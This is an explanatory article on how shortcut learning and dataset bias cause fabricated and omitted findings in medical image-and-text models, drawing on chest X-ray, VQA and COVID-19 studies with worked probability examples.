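# Shortcut learning and dataset bias as causes of hallucination in medical multimodal models

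## How medical image-and-text models learn, and when a learned regularity becomes a hallucination

A medical vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes a medical image and text as input and produces text. Researchers build these models mainly for two tasks. In report generation, the model writes a radiology report from an image, most often a chest X-ray, and a radiologist then checks the report. In medical visual question answering (medical VQA), the model answers a question about an image, such as whether the left lung is visible or which organ looks abnormal.

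Models doing either job sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce output about a patient or an image that the available evidence does not support. This includes fabrication, which is reporting a finding that is absent (such as an enlarged heart when the heart is normal), and omission, which is failing to report one that is present. *Looking at Radiology Report Generation through a Causal Lens* (Kumar, Shejole and Bhattacharyya, 2026) defines hallucination as describing a condition that is not in the image, which excludes omission. *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of general-purpose models, lists both missing and invented objects but adds that research concentrates on invented ones because people notice gaps in a caption less. Omission belongs in the definition for radiology because a missed pneumothorax (air between the lung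 and the chest wall) may be the worst error in a report, even if focusing on invented objects is reasonable for everyday photographs.

Some causes of hallucination lie in the data. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right output in the training or test data but is not the evidence the task calls for. Dataset bias is a regularity that comes from how people collected, labelled or wrote the data, and it may not hold in a hospital that uses the model. Dataset bias creates shortcut cues, and the model learns to rely on them during training.

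### From an image to a sentence

Most VLMs have three parts, which Bai and colleagues describe. An image encoder, already trained on pictures, turns the image into numerical vectors. A language model, already trained on a very large body of text, generates the written output. An interface between them converts the image vectors into input that the language model can process like extra words. In the LLaVA family of models, this interface is a single linear layer or a small network; MiniGPT-4 uses a set of learnable queries that extract information from the image vectors. A few models, including Google's Gemini, learn from both images and text from the start instead of combining pretrained parts.

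The language model then generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each new token depends on the image, the prompt and the tokens already written.

Training usually has two stages. Developers first freeze the encoder and the language model and train only the interface between them, using pairs of images and texts. They then tune the model on triples of image, instruction and response, often changing the language model's parameters too. Medical models are trained on clinical data. The dataset collected for *CXR-LLaVA*, a chest X-ray model from January 2025, contains 592,580 frontal films, of which 217,699 have free-text reports and the rest have only labels.

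The usual objective is cross-entropy, the same one that trains text-only language models:

L = − Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, image, prompt)

Here wₜ is the t-th token of the human-written text, and p is the probability that the model gave it. The loss falls whenever the model puts more probability on the token that came next. That probability is conditioned on the image, but also on other inputs, including the preceding words. If the words so far are "no pleural effusion or", then "pneumothorax" is a very good guess whatever the film shows, and the model can get almost the lowest possible loss on that token without using the image.

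### The reports, the labels and the question sets

Much of the work on chest X-rays uses MIMIC-CXR. *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs with free-text reports* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes 377,110 images from 227,835 examinations of 65,379 patients, all of whom had come to the emergency department of one Boston hospital between 2011 and 2016. Each examination comes with the report that a radiologist dictated during routine care. Besides the image, the radiologist had a short summary of the patient's condition, the reason for the examination, and earlier images for comparison. Johnson and colleagues removed the clinical-information segment from the reports before release. The text that a model learns to reproduce therefore draws partly on facts that the paired image does not contain, and the model can learn those parts only from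 regularities in the data.

Free text is awkward to count, which is why researchers convert it into labels. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, did so for 224,316 chest X-rays of 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital, using software that searches each report for 14 observations: twelve pathologies, support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, and "No Finding". The software works by rules:

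- It finds mentions of an observation by matching phrases from a list that radiologists drew up.
- It classes each mention as uncertain or negative if a rule for uncertainty or negation fires, and as positive if none does.
- It merges the mentions. One positive mention makes the observation positive; failing that, an uncertain mention makes it uncertain; failing that, a negative mention makes it negative. An observation that the report never mentions stays blank.

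In one worked example, the labeling software marks "no pleural effusion or pneumothorax" as negative for both conditions, "old right rib fractures" as positive for fracture, and a pattern that might reflect an atypical infection as uncertain for pneumonia. According to *CheXbert* (2020), researchers later ran the same software on the MIMIC-CXR reports to label the same 14 observations.

The software labels reports well. On 1,000 reports annotated by two radiologists, its F1 score (which penalises both misses and false alarms, with 1 as the maximum) was 0.969 for finding mentions, 0.952 for negations and 0.848 for uncertainty. But a label can match the report and still be wrong about the image, a discrepancy that *VisualCheXbert* (2021) examines. The obvious problem is findings that the report doesn't mention. A radiologist who does not mention a rib fracture may have seen none, or may have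 seen an old one and thought it irrelevant. In the label counts that Irvin and colleagues published, positive, uncertain and negative add up to 100% for every observation, so unmentioned findings must be counted as negative, which makes them training examples of absence.

Medical VQA datasets are far smaller. *SLAKE* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2021) has 642 images from three public collections and 14,028 question-answer pairs in English and Chinese. Doctors chose the questions from templates, which they could edit or rewrite. VQA-RAD, an older dataset, has 315 images and 3,515 pairs (*Vision-Language Models for Medical Report Generation and Visual Question Answering*, 2024). Both are still used. *Location-Aware Fine-Grained Representation Learning for Medical Vision Foundation Models* (2026), for example, trains on 4,919 English pairs from SLAKE and excludes questions that allow only one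 answer.

### Why the objective rewards shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the general account of shortcut learning and illustrates it with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In every training picture, the stars were at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes were moved, because it had learned only where they appeared. Shape, position and the number of white pixels (moons are smaller than stars) each separated stars from moons in the training pictures, so those pictures gave no indication of which rule was intended.

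A shortcut is a rule that succeeds on test data drawn from the same distribution as the training data but fails when the distribution changes in a way that leaves the intended rule intact. A standard benchmark splits its data randomly into training and test sets, so it tests only the first, easier condition.

*Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026) formalizes this argument. Let x be the whole input, y the right output, and z some spurious part of x, such as a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its films. If P(y | z) is close to P(y | x) on the training data, then a function of z alone reaches nearly the lowest loss available, and using the rest of x would barely reduce it. Training may well stop there, since cross-entropy, as Geirhos and colleagues note, encourages networks to stop learning once they have a simple predictor. A bigger dataset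 does not reliably help, because if all the data were collected in the same way, the regularity appears in the same proportion of examples.

Geirhos and colleagues wrote mostly about classifiers, which they contrast with generative models that have to capture what realistic examples look like. Generating text doesn't protect a VLM from shortcut learning on images, because it never has to reproduce the image and can discard any part that does little to predict the words. It can also find shortcuts in the question and in its own previous sentences, which an image classifier doesn't have.

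### Prior odds: a worked example

*A Causal Approach to Mitigate Modality Preference Bias* (Ye, Naseem and colleagues, 2024) reports the balance of yes and no answers in the SLAKE dataset to the question "Are there abnormalities in this image?" Yes outnumbers no by 59 to 1 in the training set, 9 to 1 in the validation set and 12 to 0 in the test set. A model that always answers yes therefore scores 90% on this question in validation and 100% in the test. The figures appear to be raw counts, since a reduced ratio would not be written as 12 to 0, so the training set probably contains only one "no" answer to this question.

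Using the image can reduce the training loss on this SLAKE question only slightly. A model that doesn't see the image and gives "yes" a probability of 59/60 has an average loss of 0.085, in natural-log units, so reading the image perfectly could lower the loss by at most 0.085. If the answers were evenly split, the lowest possible loss without the image would be 0.693, and perfect reading could lower it by about eight times as much.

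The effect on an individual answer follows from Bayes' rule in its odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of yes against no before seeing the image. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing this image if the answer is yes, divided by its probability if the answer is no. For example, if a healthy-looking scan is ten times more probable when the answer is no, the likelihood ratio is 1/10.

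| | Prior odds (yes : no) | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds | Probability of yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE training set | 59 : 1 | 1/10 | 5.9 : 1 | 86% |
| Even prior | 1 : 1 | 1/10 | 0.1 : 1 | 9% |

With the SLAKE prior, the model still answers "yes," reporting an abnormality that the scan gives good reason to doubt. It answers "no" only when the image evidence favors "no" by more than 59 to 1.

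Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the frequencies in the training data, and those frequencies follow the formula. A perfectly fitted model would therefore produce the false "yes" whether or not it carries out the multiplication as a separate step, so better optimisation on the same data would not remove this error.

Whether the answer is a mistake depends on where the ratio of yes to no answers comes from. Suppose a clinic sees only referred patients, and its scans are abnormal at that same ratio. Then the model is right to lean toward yes, and a good radiologist there would too. The ratio is a legitimate prior in that case because it matches the true prevalence of disease where people use the model. SLAKE's ratio comes from how the dataset was built. Liu and colleagues took images from public collections, and doctors then chose which questions to attach to each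 image. Liu and colleagues do not explain the ratio, but doctors may have asked about abnormalities more often when an image showed a tumour, and asked something else, such as which organ is on the left, when the abdomen looked healthy. No step in building the dataset was designed to match the disease rate of any hospital, so a model that carries the ratio into one is using a shortcut.

The dataset was meant to avoid this problem. The paper describes the answers as "balanced in general", and "Is this a study of the abdomen?" was asked equally often of abdominal and other images. The question about abnormalities was evidently not balanced this way. The paper also cites as a sign of balance that overall accuracy (72.73% for the English baseline) is roughly the average of the scores on open-ended and closed-ended questions. At most, this shows that the two kinds of question are about equally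 common, which doesn't tell us the ratio of yes to no within one question. Because each category of scan was divided between training and test in the same proportions, the test set inherited the skew, which later re-split question sets are meant to correct.

*Recalibration of deep learning models for abnormality detection in smartphone-captured chest radiograph* gives the share of training images labelled "No finding" in two real hospital datasets as 33.3% for MIMIC-CXR and 8.85% for CheXpert. Those shares correspond to prior odds for a normal film of about 1 to 2 and 1 to 10. If a film's appearance favours "normal" by 5 to 1, the posterior odds are 2.5 to 1 for normal after training on MIMIC-CXR and about 2 to 1 against after training on CheXpert, so the same film gets opposite reports. Some of the gap between the datasets presumably reflects different patients and some of it different reporting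 and labelling, but the percentages alone don't show how much each contributes.

If the local prevalence is known, one can correct a single yes-or-no answer by dividing its odds by the training odds and multiplying by the local odds. A report is harder to correct because it has dozens of sentences, each word has its own prior given the words before it, and nobody has a table of the right priors for a particular hospital.

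### Which hallucinations shortcuts can explain

A model can rely on a shortcut for a long time without hallucinating. For example, a model that always answers "yes" is correct on all twelve of SLAKE's test questions about abnormalities. It hallucinates the first time it is asked about a healthy scan, because it still answers "yes" when there is no abnormality.

Other hallucinations have little to do with shortcuts. *MedHEval* (Chang, Kass-Hout and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 15,976 question-answer pairs built around three types of error. In visual misinterpretation, the model misreads the image. In the paper's example, it names a spleen and an enlarged heart that are not there and adds a measurement of 16 cm. In knowledge deficiency, the model reads the image correctly but applies false medical knowledge, as when it describes a lung consolidation accurately and then gives asthma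 and pleural effusion as its causes. In context misalignment, the model fails to account for the patient's history or test results, such as when it denies a link to pneumonia that the clinical record supports.

Chang and colleagues do not trace these types of hallucination to shortcuts, but shortcuts are directly connected to visual misinterpretation. A skewed prior or a stray mark on the film can lead a model to report an enlarged heart that isn't there or to omit an unusual finding. Fabrications and omissions need to be measured separately. On 490 MIMIC-CXR cases, two medical models of the same generation, CheXagent and RadFM, had nearly equal fabrication rates: 6.88% and 6.89% of the findings they reported were missing from the radiologist's report. But CheXagent recovered 33.93% of the key findings, while RadFM recovered only 24.66%.

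Errors attributed to knowledge deficiency may or may not involve a shortcut. A model that has never learned what causes consolidation can answer wrongly without using one. But if it answers "pleural effusion", the error could also come from co-occurrence, meaning that the two findings appear together in the data more often than chance would give. Kumar and colleagues describe this failure in report generation, where a model mentions disease B whenever disease A is present. The two explanations can't be distinguished from the output alone.

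Shortcut learning explains context misalignment least well. When the decisive fact is in a patient record that the model never received, the model cannot recover it by making better use of the image. If a model keeps giving a habitual answer even when the history is in the prompt, it could be relying on a shortcut, but this has to be shown case by case. Chang and colleagues tried several remedies, most of them aimed at visual bias, and these helped less with errors of knowledge and context, which is consistent with shortcuts playing a smaller part in those errors.

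These categories need some caution because each describes how a question was designed, not what went wrong inside the model. For example, one contextual question states that the X-ray shows an opacity at the base of the right lung and that the patient has had pneumonia in the left lower lobe. The question is whether the two are likely to be related, so the model doesn't have to find the opacity itself. LLaVA-NeXT 13B, a general-purpose model, answered only 53.4% of the chest X-ray questions on visual content correctly but scored above 80% on the contextual ones.

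## Image cues that stand in for disease

A shortcut enters the generated report when a visible feature of the image correlates with a diagnosis in the training data, the image encoder learns to represent that feature, and the language model turns the representation into text about disease.

Doctors often treat pneumothorax by putting a drain into the chest, so many archived films with "pneumothorax" in the report also show a drain. The drain is a bright line with sharp edges, much easier to detect than the faint edge of a collapsed lung. Encoding the drain helps lower the training loss, and the language model learns to give "pneumothorax" a higher probability when a drain is present. The model may then fabricate a pneumothorax when the lung has re-expanded but the drain is still in place. It may also omit an untreated pneumothorax because there is no drain, even though untreated patients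 most need the finding reported.

*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) lists other cues of this kind: the marker that shows the patient's left side, signs of an intensive-care setting, visible traces of age, sex and body size, and devices such as pacemakers. It also includes a less familiar cue, the presence of another disease. A model may raise its estimate of pneumonia because the film shows an unrelated abnormality.

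*AR-RRG* (2026), which proposes a report-generation method, includes a case in which medical devices may have led a model to report more lung disease than the patient had. The film came from an intensive-care patient with a breathing tube, a stomach tube, a catheter in a neck vein and a hazy area in the upper right lung. A baseline model that worked from the image alone wrote "bilateral diffuse infiltrates" (haze spread through both lungs), which the patient did not have, and mentioned none of the devices. The tubes may still have led it to report severe disease, since a model can use a device without naming it. A single report can't confirm this. Testing it would require removing the tubes from the film and checking whether the sentence changed.

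Most experiments that make such changes use classifiers, which output a probability for each disease instead of text. These experiments can show that a network learns a cue from images, but the classifiers have no language model to turn the cue into a sentence.

### When the hospital predicts the diagnosis

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained convolutional neural networks (CNNs, the standard image classifiers of the time) on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They reserved X-rays from an Indiana hospital network for external testing. The share of X-rays labeled as showing pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% at Indiana.

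They measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen film with the disease above a randomly chosen film without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Training films | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested at NIH | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
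| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.815 |

The model trained on films from both Mount Sinai and NIH scored 0.931 on a test set that mixed the two, far above its score on either hospital's films alone. Only the mixed set involves comparing a Mount Sinai film with pneumonia to an NIH film without it, and a model can get that comparison right by recognising the hospital.

Zech and colleagues tested how well the hospital alone predicted pneumonia. A rule that ranked every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film, ignoring the lungs, reached an AUC of 0.861 on the mixed test set. It scored this high because about 91% of the pneumonia films in the two collections came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the films without pneumonia came from the NIH. For a rule with only two possible scores, the AUC is the average of those two shares, or 0.86. Based on the hospital alone, the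 odds of pneumonia were about 43 times as high for a Mount Sinai film as for an NIH film.

A network trained to identify the hospital a film came from was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test films and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. Side markers influenced its predictions, but many other parts of the film also indicated the hospital.

None of this proves that the pneumonia model used the hospital as a cue, so the team built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. Each set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and the same overall rate of pneumonia. When the two hospitals had equal rates, the model did about as well in Indiana as on its own mixed test set. When one hospital had roughly ten times the rate of the other, the model's score on the mixed test set rose, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. This is the paper's best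 evidence that the model used the hospital, because the disease was no easier to see in the unbalanced sets.

On the Indiana data, the model trained on both hospitals scored higher (0.815) than either single-hospital model, so pooling the data apparently did not make it a worse detector. Pooling did inflate the internal score to a level that no new hospital would match. The Indiana comparison is imprecise, because Indiana had only 39 films with pneumonia and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

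A report generator trained only on MIMIC-CXR can't learn differences between hospitals, because all the films in that dataset come from one hospital, but differences within the hospital remain. Zech and colleagues found that networks could recognise which department of Mount Sinai had taken a portable film, and inpatients and emergency patients have different diseases.

### When sick and healthy films come from different sources

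Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers trained detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another. Any consistent difference between the sources then predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this setup with 408 positive X-rays from a public collection, assembled from websites and figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative X-rays from the NIH. The classifiers did very well on held-out X-rays from the same sources but lost about half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

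DeGrave and colleagues tested several explanations for the drop that did not involve shortcuts. Simpler networks showed the same drop, so excess capacity was not the cause. The published figures might also have shown unusually obvious disease, whereas the Spanish patients had a positive laboratory test and sometimes clear lungs. To check this, the team relabelled the Spanish films so that only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 counted as positive, and the drop remained.

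They then edited the films by hand. Saliency maps, which show the pixels that most influence an output, had highlighted the side markers. In one pair of films, moving the marker from the positive film to the negative one raised the predicted log odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. The reverse swap lowered the log odds by 5.63. As a control, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. By the published p-values, only four of these had a larger effect than the first swap, and none had a larger effect than the second. Moving the shoulders in a negative film to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive films, raised the log odds by 6.57.

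Testing at a new hospital does not catch every such cue. DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks to recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, and these networks worked well on films from outside hospitals. If either attribute is correlated with COVID-19 in both the training and outside data, a classifier could use it and still pass the outside test. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the classifiers' performance came from real signs of disease. This goes somewhat further than their evidence, which shows that cues that carry over between hospitals were available, but not how much the classifiers relied on them.

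One can crop a marker off a film. Contrast and sharpness are harder to remove, because lung disease itself shows up as a change in contrast. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, found a way to look for these cues before anyone trains a diagnostic model:

- They split 46,894 normal films from MIMIC-CXR at random into two groups and altered the contrast, or the sharpness, of one group.
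- They trained a network to tell the groups apart. With no disease on the films, it could learn only the alteration.
- They tested the network on COVID-19 films from one health system, where positive and negative patients came from the same hospitals in the same months. It had to score near chance there, and near-perfectly once they added the alteration to one class.
- They ran the networks that passed on other datasets. If a contrast detector can separate COVID-19 patients from the rest, contrast goes with the diagnosis in that dataset.

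On COVIDx, a popular public dataset, the sharpness detector reached an AUC of 0.84 and the contrast detector 0.81. On three datasets assembled by medical institutions, both scored between 0.45 and 0.56. Zhang and colleagues then trained one diagnostic model on COVIDx and another on the films from the single health system. The COVIDx model scored 1.00 on its own test set but between 0.57 and 0.61 on the three outside datasets. The other model scored 0.78 on its own test set and between 0.75 and 0.79 outside, so choosing by internal score would have favored the model that generalized worse.

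The detectors show that a dataset contains a cue, but not that a particular model relied on it. COVIDx may well contain other cues, and comparing the two diagnostic models can't separate the effects of those cues from the effects of contrast and sharpness.

### Hiding the lungs

If a classifier still detects lung disease with the lungs blacked out, it must be using something else. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Mask of Truth* on 93,203 films from PadChest, a Spanish dataset, with one CNN design and five conditions. They trained separate models on full films, films without lungs and films with only lungs. Some masks followed the outline of the lungs, and others were rectangles around them, which hide their shape and most of the heart.

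Models trained on X-rays with the whole rectangle around the lungs removed reached an AUC of at least 0.74 for every condition. The lowest score, for pneumonia, is the most informative because pneumonia lies inside the lungs. Fluid around the lungs can extend past a mask that follows their outline, so a good score for pleural effusion with that mask is less surprising. A simple statistical model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam scored 0.60 for pneumonia, so the remaining pixels contained predictive information beyond those three facts.

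The models trained on full films are closer to what a hospital would use, and for every condition they performed better on films with the lungs removed than on films showing only the lungs. When the mask followed the lung outline and left only the lungs visible, these models scored near or below chance for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), effusion and pneumonia. This could be partly because lungs on a black background look unlike the films used in training. Scores improved greatly when the whole rectangle around the lungs was visible, which suggests that the models rely on features near the lungs.

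A radiology resident with five years' experience read some of the same masked films. He found two of the 35 cases of disease in images without lungs, and one of those was an enlarged heart that the mask had left visible. The comparison with the models isn't quite fair, because he practised on ten images while some of them had trained on tens of thousands of lungless films. Still, his result makes it unlikely that the masks had left ordinary medical evidence visible.

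On the NIH data, the models trained on images with the lungs removed scored between 0.51 and 0.63, as expected if they had learned cues specific to the Spanish dataset. But the models trained on lungs alone also did poorly there, so the drop is not specific to shortcuts.

Sourget and colleagues also found a shortcut that this test would miss, because it was inside the region that the test treats as legitimate evidence. On 1,345 photographs of the retina, a glaucoma classifier fell to around chance without the optic disc, the structure that doctors examine, and did best with only the disc visible. Enlarging the visible disc area in just one of the two classes raised the AUC to 1.0, so the model relied at least partly on the size of the disc. Size alone does not indicate glaucoma, so doctors look at the proportions within the disc.

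### Adding a disease to a healthy film

Editing an X-ray can test a more specific claim than hiding half of it. RoentMod is an image editor that adds a finding named in a short text prompt to a real chest X-ray. Cooke and colleagues built it by loading the weights of RoentGen, which generates synthetic chest X-rays, into a general image-editing system. Two readers judged 745 of 800 edited X-rays realistic. Six of the eight findings appeared as requested in 89% to 99% of cases, and the team dropped the other two, emphysema and lung nodules.

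They then took X-rays with no recorded abnormality from MIMIC-CXR, added one finding at a time, and ran four existing models on the original and edited images. If a model identifies each disease from its own signs, adding fluid in the lungs (edema) should barely change its estimate for a hernia. But in all four models, adding one finding changed the estimates for the others. ElixrB, a foundation model (a large model meant for many tasks), was among the most affected: its rankings for pneumonia and edema rose by 58 to 75 percentiles after unrelated findings were added. Ark+, another foundation model, was the least affected, but adding a lung mass still raised its rankings for every other finding by 20 to 58 percentiles.

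These figures are ranks, so a film can climb from the 30th to the 80th percentile for hernia and still have a low predicted probability, because hernias are rare. The experiment shows that the models mix up abnormalities, but it doesn't measure how often this would lead them to hallucinate one.

Some of the changes are also reasonable. Edema often comes from a failing heart, and the readers saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the films where the editor had added edema. The editor also enlarged the heart in 35% to 50% of the films where the prompt asked for something else. A model that raised its estimate of an enlarged heart on those films was partly right.

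Zhang and colleagues' contrast detector separated RoentGen's synthetic films from real ones almost perfectly (an AUC of 0.05, where 0 means perfect separation with the labels reversed). RoentMod inherits RoentGen's weights, but it edits real films instead of generating new ones, and Cooke and colleagues found no major change in pixel intensities after editing. However, they compared edited films with untouched originals, so a model could be responding partly to traces left by the editor. Passing a healthy film through RoentMod without adding a disease would help to separate the effect of these traces from that of the disease.

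Cooke and colleagues also used the edited films to correct the problem. They trained a new classifier on real NIH films and edited versions of them, then compared it with TorchXRayVision, an existing classifier trained on NIH films alone. The AUCs below are for real films from the NIH and PadChest.

| Finding | NIH, real films only | NIH, with edited films | PadChest, real films only | PadChest, with edited films |
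|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.907 | 0.950 | 0.890 | 0.907 |
| Edema | 0.766 | 0.901 | 0.762 | 0.796 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.862 | 0.909 | 0.832 | 0.847 |
| Pneumonia | 0.678 | 0.746 | 0.664 | 0.675 |
| Hernia | 0.820 | 0.922 | 0.784 | 0.898 |
| Lung mass | 0.810 | 0.854 | 0.841 | 0.833 |

The retrained classifier's gains on the NIH films are large. On PadChest, the Spanish dataset, most of them shrink to one to three points, with hernia the exception, and the score for lung masses falls slightly. The two classifiers were also developed separately, so other differences in training may have contributed to these results. The older one used a different split of the NIH data and may have trained on some of the test films, which would give it an advantage. Ark+, which was trained on far more data, beat the retrained classifier on PadChest for everything except hernia.

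After retraining, most of the spurious increases on the edited films disappeared, but some were replaced by spurious decreases. Every edited film had exactly one added finding, and the new classifier learned to lower its estimate for one disease when it detected another. This would cause omissions in a real hospital, where patients often have several findings at once. To fix this, Cooke and colleagues suggest using edited films with several findings.

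Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, penalised a classifier during training whenever a heatmap of its activity was stronger outside the lungs than inside. They also penalised it for depending much more on one of shape, texture or brightness than on the others. Its F1 score rose from 0.899 to 0.931. But the study repeated an older mistake by taking both its training and test films from one COVID-19 collection that combines many sources. The team also enlarged the smaller classes with rotated, flipped and blurred copies before dividing the data, so versions of the same film may have been in both the training and test sets. The higher score is therefore no evidence that the model stopped using source cues, some of which, like contrast, are also present inside the lungs.

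### Hidden findings in generated reports

*SHOVIR* (Ruffini, Salmé and colleagues, June 2026) extended the occlusion test to models that write reports. The benchmark uses films from MIMIC-CXR and PadChest-GR on which boxes mark each finding, and it gives each box a CheXpert label. A model writes a report from the unaltered film and again from versions with particular regions hidden. Comparing the findings in these reports, disease by disease, distinguishes two faults.

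In a direct shortcut, the model still reports a finding after the region that shows it has been removed. In a contextual shortcut, the model stops reporting a finding when the benchmark hides a different disease on the same film, even though the evidence for the first finding is still visible. For example, if a film shows both a pleural effusion and an enlarged heart, a model that still reports the effusion after the effusion is hidden is using a direct shortcut, and one that stops reporting it after the heart is hidden is using a contextual shortcut.

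| Region hidden | If the model uses the visible effusion | If it uses a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| The effusion | It stops reporting the effusion | It still reports the effusion (direct) |
| The heart | It still reports the effusion | It stops reporting the effusion (contextual) |

The direct kind corresponds to fabrication. The contextual kind produces an omission, which puts patients at risk if they have an effusion without the finding that usually accompanies it. The model is correct on the clean film either way, so ordinary scoring, which compares its report with the radiologist's, can't detect the fault.

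Ruffini and colleagues tested eight VLMs on the benchmark. Shortcut behaviour varied substantially between models and between the two datasets, and the models that wrote the best reports from clean films were not necessarily the ones that relied most on the right region. A hospital choosing between report generators by report quality could therefore pick one with worse visual grounding (how much a statement depends on the part of the image that shows the evidence for it). Because of the variation between datasets, a shortcut rate measured on films from Boston does not carry over to films from Spain.

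### Why a finding can survive occlusion

Occlusion shows that a model did not need the hidden region to write a sentence, but not what it relied on instead. A pacemaker elsewhere on the film could have prompted "the heart is enlarged". So could a language prior (the answer a model favours from the wording alone) or frequency bias (the tendency to over-report findings that are common in the training data), neither of which is an image cue. Running the model without an image gives a rough idea of how often it would write the sentence anyway.

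The box may also leave real evidence in view. Disease usually extends beyond it, and a large effusion can push the heart to one side. *JECT* (2026) studies chest CT models that learn by predicting the hidden parts of a scan from the visible parts. The researchers hid each annotated finding with a margin around it, let the model fill in the gap, and had a second, smaller model estimate from the result whether the finding was there. The estimated probability fell by 0.050 to 0.168, so the models filled the gap with something closer to normal. But the AUC for telling scans with a finding from scans without fell by only 0.02 to 0.04, so most of the information was still available from the rest of the scan.

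In the same experiment, giving the models the patient's written report restored detection to at least its level on the unhidden scan. These models don't write reports, and the result may not carry over from CT to plain films, but it is a good reason to control the text in an occlusion test. If the prompt includes "known effusion, follow-up", a model that still reports the effusion after that region is hidden may be repeating the prompt.

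In models that write text, what looks like a contextual shortcut in the image may instead come from the wording of past reports. If the heart is hidden, the report may no longer open with an enlarged heart, which makes "pleural effusion" a less likely continuation even if the encoder represents the effusion exactly as before. One could test this by hiding the heart but forcing the report to begin with the original sentence. If the report then mentions the effusion again, the model had omitted it because that sentence was missing.

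The blank box used to hide part of the film could itself change the shortcut counts, because a model that has never seen one may mistake it for dense disease or write a worse report overall. Researchers can correct for this with the control that DeGrave and colleagues used for side markers, which is to hide patches of the same size in places with no finding and count only the effect beyond that. Filling the region with realistic healthy tissue would make the film look more natural, but the image generator would leave its own traces. In *Do Clinical VLMs Need Dense Visual Tokens?*, Lechuga López, Rudner and Shamout use their own version of LLaVA-Rad, a chest X-ray report generator. They leave the film unaltered and remove or randomly sample the image vectors before these reach the language model. This avoids the box, but the language model still receives an input unlike those in its training.

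It is uncertain how far the classifier results apply to VLMs. The films and labels overlap heavily, and ElixrB's results show that large-scale training does not remove the problem. But a report gives an encoder much more to learn from than a single yes-or-no label, such as where the haze is, how large the effusion is and where each tube ends. This detail might push the encoder towards the real evidence. Even with a good image representation, though, the language model can generate text from learned language patterns instead of the image. *Localizing Before Answering* (2025), a benchmark for medical models that answer questions about images, distinguishes robustness to visual shortcuts from robustness to textual ones.

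## Reliance on text in place of the image

A medical VLM usually receives text along with the image, such as a question, the patient's history or a preliminary reading. If the text alone predicts the right answer in training, the model can learn to make little use of the image. It then follows the text when the two disagree, a tendency called text dominance. The result is a fabrication if the text mentions a disease that the image does not show, and an omission if the text describes a healthy patient but the image shows disease.

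### Why joint training can settle on one input

*UniMod* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that learns to detect glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, from photographs of the retina and doctors' notes. A note may contain the words "suspected glaucoma". The language model was trained earlier on text containing such words, so it needs few examples to connect them with the answer. The evidence in the photograph, such as the proportions of the optic disc, is subtler, and the model still has to learn to recognize it.

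Both inputs share one training signal. For a yes-or-no answer, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for any parameter θ in the image pathway is

∂L/∂θ = (p − y) × ∂s/∂θ

Here y is 1 if the patient has glaucoma and 0 otherwise, p is the model's probability of glaucoma, and s is that probability expressed as log odds. The factor p − y is the remaining error, which has a size of about 0.5 when the model is guessing. Gu and colleagues trained a model on both inputs together, and its loss ended at 0.026, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 97.4%. The remaining error is then about 0.026, so an example changes the image pathway roughly a nineteenth as much as at the start, other things being equal. The formula gives this reduction even though the text accounts for most of the drop in error.

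The image pathway can stay undertrained even when the images are informative. Gu and colleagues trained the same base model, InternVL2.5-8B, on one input at a time. For glaucoma, it reached an AUC of 0.734 from retinal photographs and 0.814 from notes. For pleural effusion, it reached 0.909 from Stanford chest X-rays and 0.961 from the reports. The glaucoma model trained on both inputs scored 0.716 with both. Its score fell only slightly without the photograph, to 0.703, but fell to 0.627 without the note.

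The shortcut persisted without the obvious words. In the original glaucoma data, 98.6% of the notes contain the word "glaucoma", and 15.2% state that a patient has the disease although the label is negative. Before training, Gu and colleagues deleted the disease's name and related drugs and operations from the notes, and every sentence about effusion from the chest X-ray reports. Other clues remained, such as "optic disc cupping", a doctor's written description of the visual evidence.

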